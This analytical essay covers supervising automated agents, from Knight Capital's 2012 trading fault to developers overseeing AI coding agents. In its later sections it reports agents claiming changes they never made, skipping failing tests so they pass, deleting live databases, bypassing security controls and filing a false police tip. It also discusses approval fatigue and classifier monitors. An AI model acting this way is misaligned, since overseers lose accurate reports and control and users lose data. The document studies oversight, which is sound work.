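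The step looked sensible at the time because Knight had introduced new software that morning and the trouble began as soon as the market opened. Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, studied an outage at an online marketplace and found that engineers first looked for a link with recent software changes and widened the search only if they found none. *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response*, a study of outages at internet companies, found that engineers gave priority to recent changes even when other evidence may have favoured a different explanation.

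Restoring the previous version is also a standard remedy. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) recommends building software so that its owners can easily return to an earlier version, because any update may cause unexpected problems. Staff at Knight had another reason to trust the old version, which had run without trouble until that week.

They were right that the installation had caused the problem, but the fault was on the server it had missed. In a statement the next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) still said the issue was related to the installation of trading software, and that it had since removed the software.

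The old version had been safe only because no orders carried the flag. To return to the previous day's conditions, Knight would also have had to stop accepting flagged orders or clear the flag from them. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to software incidents, warns that restoring an earlier version does not restore the rest of the system. In one of its cases, bad data left in temporary storage made the previous version look faulty too, and the engineer abandoned the rollback.

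*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Knight's failure in recommending controls such as "automated rollback", in which software restores the earlier version by itself. On its own, automated rollback could have caused the same mistake faster. The paper also recommends checking the installation on every server and deleting unused code, which would have addressed the cause.

### Finding the odd server out

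Copies of an agent can differ in ways their supervisor can't see, such as their software version, settings or stored data. Supervisors naturally expect eight copies to behave alike, so when one misbehaves, they may wrongly assume that the others probably have the same fault and that a repair for one is right for all. The staff at Knight acted on healthy units while the faulty one kept running, an error that reactor designers also worry about.

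A list of the software version on each server would have shown at once that the eighth server differed from the others. *Effective Troubleshooting*, Google's guide to diagnosing faults in large computer systems, recommends keeping such a record for every machine. The list might not have been enough, because staff who already suspected the new code could have mistaken the eighth server for the only safe one.

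They also needed a count of the orders entering and leaving each server. If the new code had been at fault, the seven servers that had it would have been sending too many orders and the eighth would have been normal. The counts would have shown that only the eighth was sending too many. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

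Even without these records, staff could have disconnected four of the eight servers and watched the total. If the flood of orders stopped, they could have inspected those four while the others kept working. If it continued, the fault was in the remaining four, and they could have disconnected two of those, then one. This would have found a single faulty server in at most three rounds, but it required a display that kept up with the trading, which Knight's did not. Still, disconnecting a healthy server only loses its work for a while, whereas changing its software can create a new fault.

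Always suspecting the old version would be no better, because the newest version is sometimes the faulty one. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made large parts of the internet unreachable. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that engineers were gradually updating a group of database servers. Every five minutes, one part of the group produced a file for the whole network. The file was bad if an updated part produced it and good otherwise, so the network kept failing and recovering. Staff at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to fail too.

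Cloudflare eventually stopped the system from producing new files and sent an earlier one to the whole network. This worked because the engineers had identified the file as the cause and had first checked that the earlier one restored service. Knight could have made a similar check by removing the new code from one server and watching that server's output before changing the other six.

Old and new parts of a system sometimes cause trouble only in combination. In one case in *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response*, engineers added a rule that sent a little web traffic to some test machines. The new rule reactivated a forgotten one that sent requests to a machine that no longer existed. Removing the test machines did not stop the errors. They stopped after an engineer removed both rules, though the team still could not fully explain why the rules had interacted.

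### Stopping first or diagnosing first

Knight's technology team tried to find the cause while SMARS was still trading. Bloomberg News, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause. The loss grew during each check, which made it more tempting to act on the first plausible explanation.

Google advises engineers in a major outage to limit the damage first, if necessary by freezing the system, and to resist the urge to start by looking for the cause. It also tells them to save the records needed for diagnosis later. Google's guide compares this to teaching new pilots to fly the aircraft before they troubleshoot.

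Whether to stop depends on what a pause would cost. Suppose stopping the router would have cost Knight $200,000 a minute (an invented figure) in lost business. A real fault cost about $10 million a minute, so stopping was worthwhile if staff saw more than a 2 per cent chance of a real fault. Within minutes of the opening, billions of dollars of shares were changing hands and the exchange was on the phone, so the chance was far higher than that.

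Supervisors still have reasons to hesitate before stopping a system. Staff who don't know which system is at fault have to stop more of them, and Knight's customers relied on the firm for a large share of their trading. Stopping would also not have removed the positions Knight had already built up. Restarting can cause trouble too. After Cloudflare restored its file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its control panel. For some agents, stopping is itself dangerous, as it was for robotaxis that waited in San Francisco's junctions. The supervisor then needs a safe state to put them in, such as parked at the kerb for a car.

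A trading router is one of the easier agents to stop, because disconnecting it from the market prevents new orders. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms normally had a switch for this and that even a minute or two of delay would have been surprising. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting its router, SMARS, when it behaved abnormally and had not told its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system. An engineer who stopped the router would therefore have had to take personal responsibility for interrupting the business, and a rule agreed beforehand would have removed much of that burden.

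### Automatic limits on trading

American brokers already had to have limits that worked without anyone's decision. The market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). It requires firms with direct access to the market to have controls reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset limit on credit or capital
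- orders outside suitable limits on price or size, judged singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule does not mention an off switch, but the SEC reasoned that the broader duty to have adequate supervisory procedures includes having guidance on disconnecting a system.

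Knight had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but too few on the orders SMARS sent out. One control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 parent orders, which were meant for the opening auction and had arrived before the market opened. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders.

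A connected limit could have worked quickly. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a firm-wide limit of $100 million, again an invented figure, would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If Knight had lost the same proportion of those positions as it did of the actual ones, the loss would have been about $7 million. The positions grew more slowly at first, so the limit would have taken longer to trigger, but the loss would have been about the same.

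Such a limit works even if nobody finds the faulty server. It would still have worked after staff removed the new code, because it applies to the total from all eight servers. But the limit works only if it is separate from the agents it restrains. Power Peg once had its own counter to stop it, but a software change had disconnected it without anyone noticing.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send faulty orders. Its first assessment of its controls under the market-access rule mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews did not consider whether Knight needed controls against that risk. In its first case under the rule,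 the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms where these limits are still missing or unreasonable, and others that exempt certain kinds of order from them. Some firms relied on several separate controls without considering the total across them, which could let a fault spread over many agents stay below every individual limit.

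FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which reject an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until a person decides whether to release it. Soft blocks let staff approve unusual but legitimate orders. But soft blocks would have been a poor defence against Knight's faulty orders, which produced nearly 1,500 trades a second, unless the first block had also paused all later orders. FINRA recommends that staff record why they release an order and that a supervisor review those reasons. It also recommends that firms test their hard blocks and make sure temporary limit increases expire.

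## Developers supervising several AI agents

A software developer in late 2026 may supervise several AI coding agents that are each doing a different job, whereas Knight's staff looked after eight copies of one program. Given instructions in ordinary language, a coding agent reads a company's code, plans a change, edits files, runs commands and tests the result. It works until it finishes, gets stuck or needs the developer's permission or advice. Meanwhile, the developer can start another agent on something else.

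In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer gives an agent a limited task with a clear goal, constraints and completion criteria, then stays close enough to interrupt. Developers increasingly judge the result by evidence the agent supplies, such as passing tests or screenshots, instead of examining all the work. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, about half a working week.

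### Agents waiting for people

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that Anthropic's employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have turned to "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10 to 22 per cent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, whose title quotes an employee.

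Agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person, which is wait time in the terms of the four-drone experiment. It builds up easily because most turns are short. A typical Claude Code turn, the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next, lasts about 45 seconds, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki of data that Anthropic published in February 2026. By the fan-out formula, a developer keeping five such agents busy would have only about 11 seconds for each reply. If each agent worked for 45 minutes at a time, the developer would have about 11 minutes per reply, but only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long.

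A waiting coding agent does much less harm than a robotaxi stopped in a junction. The developer can usually leave it until the next morning, and some of the 80 per cent may fall during nights and lunch breaks. But an employer that sees its agents idle has a reason to want developers to answer more quickly, or agents that ask fewer questions.

Anthropic sells the agents it studied. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The Guardian also said that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. The figures come from an unusually enthusiastic workplace, and other companies may never organise their work this way.

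### Four kinds of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they kept their agents under control. All of them used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The interviews produced four kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
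|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions, forbidden actions and standing instructions | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small tasks | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Occasionally glanced at the agent's log or reasoning | The agent's explanations did not always match what it did |
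| Review afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | The code was unfamiliar, and every correction called for another review |

Developers put most of their effort into planning and review. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspected this was because the tasks were small, so a developer could wait for the result and throw it away if it was wrong. Baum and colleagues advise a similar shift of effort away from monitoring, though the developers seem to have arrived at it by themselves.

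Splitting a job into smaller tasks creates more work for a developer supervising several agents. Ten tasks need ten sets of instructions and ten reviews, and after each review the developer has to recall what the next agent was doing, as the Navy's missile operators did after an interruption. Larger tasks mean fewer switches, but they give an agent more time to go wrong before the developer checks its work.

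Developers also checked agents' work more closely when a mistake would be more serious. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention, provided nobody later puts the prototype into service.

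Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025, and agents have since become much more capable. The researchers expected monitoring to matter more as tasks grew longer. Most of their participants worked at well-funded companies where the cost of running an agent hardly affected their decisions.

### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compiled a much larger collection of complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They gathered 163,487 posts published between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to find those in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not want. The model found 4,367 such posts, describing 6,623 failures. They excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task.

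They sorted the failures into 23 categories and seven groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports a change it never made |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | It takes a serious step without asking |
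| Social conduct | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It marks support tickets as resolved before customers confirm |

These shares measure what people post about, which may differ from what agents most often do. In a later survey of 73 experienced users, how often people posted about a failure on Reddit had almost no relation to how many users had experienced it. Unprompted recall was also unreliable. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure before the researchers showed them examples. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

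Survey respondents also considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. Only one of 14 people reported that an agent had exposed information, and five of 17 reported that one had bypassed a security control. Either these failures are rare or most of them go unnoticed. The survey can't show which, because people can't report failures they never noticed. Each category had only 14 to 17 ratings, so the ranking of individual failures is rough.

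Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from about 31 to 21 per cent, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks, with more room to waste time and money. Continuing to run without making progress is one of the easier faults to catch automatically. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* proposes giving agents budgets tied to their goals, because ordinary computer systems can limit a program's resources but cannot represent whether its work is still worth the resources it uses.

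### Detecting faults in work that looks finished

A coding agent may leave a fault in one of hundreds of lines of code and still produce a confident summary, whereas a drone's low battery shows up in a reading. One Reddit user found that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files, although it had reported the work as done.

Developers don't check code any faster when agents write it faster. Suppose each of five agents changes 400 lines of code an hour, and a careful developer can review 400 lines an hour. The developer would need five hours to check one hour's output. If the agents kept working, the developer could review only a fifth of their code, and a sixth agent would only add to the unreviewed code. Developers also take longer to review an agent's code than their own. One developer Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent a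 long time working out how the agent had written the program.

Developers coped with four shortcuts. Each saves a great deal of time, and each relies on something that can fail:

- **Reading the plan instead of the work.** This assumes that the agent kept to the plan. Departures from the expected course of work made up 11.5 per cent of the failures on Reddit.
- **Trusting the tests.** One developer thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all. But an agent may write the tests itself or find a way round them. A Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped.
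- **Skimming.** Developers looked over summaries, lists of changed files or diagrams for anything odd. This can reveal a file that should not have changed, but a wrong calculation in the right file looks normal.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects.** One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

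Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. That is a better check than asking one agent twice, though both may still make the same mistake if the instructions are misleading.

Agents' mistakes are harder to repair when they are found late. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 records of coding agents, run with seven advanced models, working on 89 tasks. Failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. A developer who reviews only the finished result would therefore often find the problem long after the mistake that caused it. A short check soon after the start might save more work than a longer one at the end.

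Code review also misses what an agent does outside the code. In July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An agent's final answer may show no sign of such an action. To catch it, someone has to check the record of what the agent sent externally, or software has to raise an alert when an agent submits anything to a website it has no reason to use.

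### Intervening before the damage is done

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an agent from the company Replit erased databases that were in use. A delete command can finish before a developer has read the line showing it. A developer who is busy with another agent may not notice the deletion for an hour, when stopping the agent can only prevent further damage.

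Bainbridge's rule for failures that unfold within seconds applies here, because only safeguards already in place can prevent them. A developer can withhold the password for the live database, forbid certain commands or run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do little harm. Developers can also recover deleted data if they keep backups that the agent cannot reach. But agents are useful partly because they have access to real systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new thing the agent is allowed to do.

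Claude Code originally asked for permission before each command or file change, and many users switched this off as they gained experience. In Anthropic's February data, people who had used the tool fewer than 50 times let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with 750 or more sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

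CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces Anthropic's findings, explains that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when necessary, which sounds like a sensible strategy. Interruptions would rise with this change even if users paid no closer attention, because those who switch off approval requests can no longer stop an agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more skilled from the start. Testing whether experienced users supervise better would require counting how many of the agents' serious mistakes new and experienced users each stopped in time.

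Correcting an agent mid-task often doesn't work. One developer in the Microsoft interviews found that an agent given the right information halfway through did not recover, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting a small task takes a few minutes, but when an agent has worked for hours, the developer has to decide how much of its work they can trust and keep.

### Changing the goal of an agent at work

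When a developer redirects an agent with a sentence, the agent has to fill in whatever the sentence leaves out. A Navy operator redirecting a missile doesn't have this problem, because the operator sends coordinates, which have only one meaning.

One developer gave the example of a program that travels from X to Y and stops at T for a break. An agent might just add T to the route, when the programmer wanted a new setting for the length of the stop. An experienced colleague would probably have guessed this, along with unstated requirements about security and speed. Developers who tried to fill in every missing detail ended up explaining things that seemed obvious, such as which programming language to use, and still did not know which other missing details mattered.

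An agent can complete a task and still do something its user did not want. One Reddit user wanted advice on a document, and the agent began rewriting it. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues in which people regretted delegating a task when the agent did more than they had meant to authorize, even if they rated the result as successful. Judged only by the final product, these tasks would have counted as successes.

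A developer supervising several agents also has to keep their goals consistent. If a customer changes a requirement while five agents are at work, each may have already made decisions that depend on the old requirement. The developer has to work out which agents the change affects, tell each of them and check that they have undone the right parts. One developer warned that even a single agent could make a technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere, producing a "hodgepodge".

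Several developers kept a file of standing instructions with the code, and one called it the most important thing to maintain. Such a file works a little like the group orders in OFFSET, because one edit can guide every agent that reads it. It helps most before the work starts, because an agent already running may not read the new version. Agents also sometimes ignore instructions they have read. Ignored instructions made up 13 per cent of the failures reported on Reddit.

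The developers usually agree on a plan first, so they can at least see how the agent has interpreted the goal before it acts, which is the kind of preview the captain near Cali needed.

### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

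One argument is that people using an agent must check its safety while trying to get their own work done, and they receive far more information than they can read. Repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue. People also get less practice at the work the agent does for them, so over months they become worse at judging the results. AI developers may then use people's approvals to train the next version. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more output like that, and the next supervisor will find it even harder to think critically.

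The evidence is much better for approval fatigue than for the later steps. Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of requests, and *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) gives an August figure of 97 per cent. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because a careful reviewer should also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent are harmless.

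An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding tasks gives more direct evidence. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after more than 50 requests.

If this decline depends on the number of requests, it would happen sooner with several agents. One agent that asks for permission every three minutes makes 50 requests in two and a half hours, while five such agents together make 50 in half an hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem oversight saturation and points out that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

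However, fatigue explains only a small part of the result. Testers who had seen few requests still approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so breaks and shorter shifts would not have prevented most of the approvals. Testers may have trusted the agent from the start, failed to understand the command, or seen little reason to worry because nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment. Developers protecting their own company's data might do better.

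Over longer periods, people also seem to review agents' work less closely. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code. This fits Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's account, but reviewers would behave the same way if the agents had improved or if the reviewers had learned to give better instructions. Moray and Inagaki's objection to the complacency experiments applies here too, because checking less is a mistake only if the fault rate doesn't justify it.

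The evidence on skill loss is weaker still. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with AI had less connectivity between parts of the brain. They may have been thinking less about the essay, but the result doesn't show that they had lost an ability or would be worse at catching an agent's mistakes. The paper also relies on developers' own accounts and on the Microsoft interviews, which Passi helped to analyse. The developer who struggled to change a font size was unfamiliar with the code, and might have had the same trouble with code written by a colleague.

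Anthropic's engineers have described something closer to real skill loss. According to second-brain-nuxt's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, they could take on a wider range of work but felt they were losing deep expertise through lack of practice, including some they needed to supervise Claude. These are impressions, and Anthropic cautions that its engineers have unusually early access to new tools. Bainbridge gave good reasons to expect skills to fade. To measure any loss, researchers would have to test how well developers find faults in code, test them again after a year of relying on agents, and compare them with others who had kept programming by hand.

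Nobody has yet shown the last step, in which approvals from tired developers make the next model harder to supervise. It is plausible wherever a company trains models on approvals without checking whether the work deserved them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that agents take actions rather than return results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is slight evidence that people do adapt, though it has the weaknesses already described.

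The paper's remedies would be useful even if the skill loss turned out to be small. Reviewers could record their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, examine related changes together and regularly do some of the work without AI. Employers could rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding them for how much they produce. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The paper warns that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer might use the results to judge staff instead of improving the system.

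### Asking people less often

Anthropic's remedy is for its agents to ask for permission much less often. In auto mode, a separate AI program called a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on most of its paid plans would use auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user had chosen otherwise. The change suits people with several agents, because reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

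Anthropic tested the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown to people, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Its results did not get worse in longer sessions. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* reports how far the two sets of decisions overlapped, which gives this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
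| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the person to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 5 per cent of the commands the classifier missed, so they were a poor backup.

The comparison counts only the dangerous commands that each side missed. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent, so a full comparison would also count the harmless commands that each side refused. Anthropic designed both the test and the product, and the commands that cause real accidents may be less obviously dangerous than the ones it planted.

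Data from actual use show a similar pattern. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model rate the harm in each from 0 to 10, where deleting records from a live database scored 7. Serious harm that the user hadn't clearly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with human approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

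In one case described in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public website instead. A classifier blocked the upload because the new destination was public. A person who had approved dozens of uploads that day could easily have missed the change of destination.

Fewer requests also leave people with more attention for the decisions they are good at. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. A plan shows what the agent intends to do, and the developer knows best whether that is what they want. The rejections show that people read the plans, but don't prove that they are good at spotting dangerous ones, because some of the rejections will be changes of mind or requests for more detail.

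Auto mode still needs a human supervisor. Anthropic recommends that a person review changes to live systems, and the session returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, according to 9to5Mac. The person then takes over an agent they have not been watching, just after it has been trying to do things it shouldn't. A good handover would show what the agent was attempting, what the classifier blocked and why, as the short replays did for the people helping Carnegie Mellon's robots.

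The classifier judges only whether an action is safe and authorised, so it will not catch a false report, a forgotten requirement or a program that gives the wrong answer. It may also increase the amount of work that needs checking. 9to5Mac reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are sets of changes ready to go into the main program. Developers save time on approvals, but they have more code to review unless other tools do some of the reviewing.

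### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. A coding agent does not fall under it merely because it writes software, but an agent used for one of these purposes could. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

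Under the Act, this was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

These duties closely match detection and intervention, but cover changing an agent's goals less fully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi object that rules like these list abilities an overseer must have but don't address whether anyone could realistically use them at every decision. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the command even though they had a clear description of it and a button to refuse it. To show that its oversight works, a company would need to measure how many planted faults its staff catch at the end of a shift, with the usual number of agents running.
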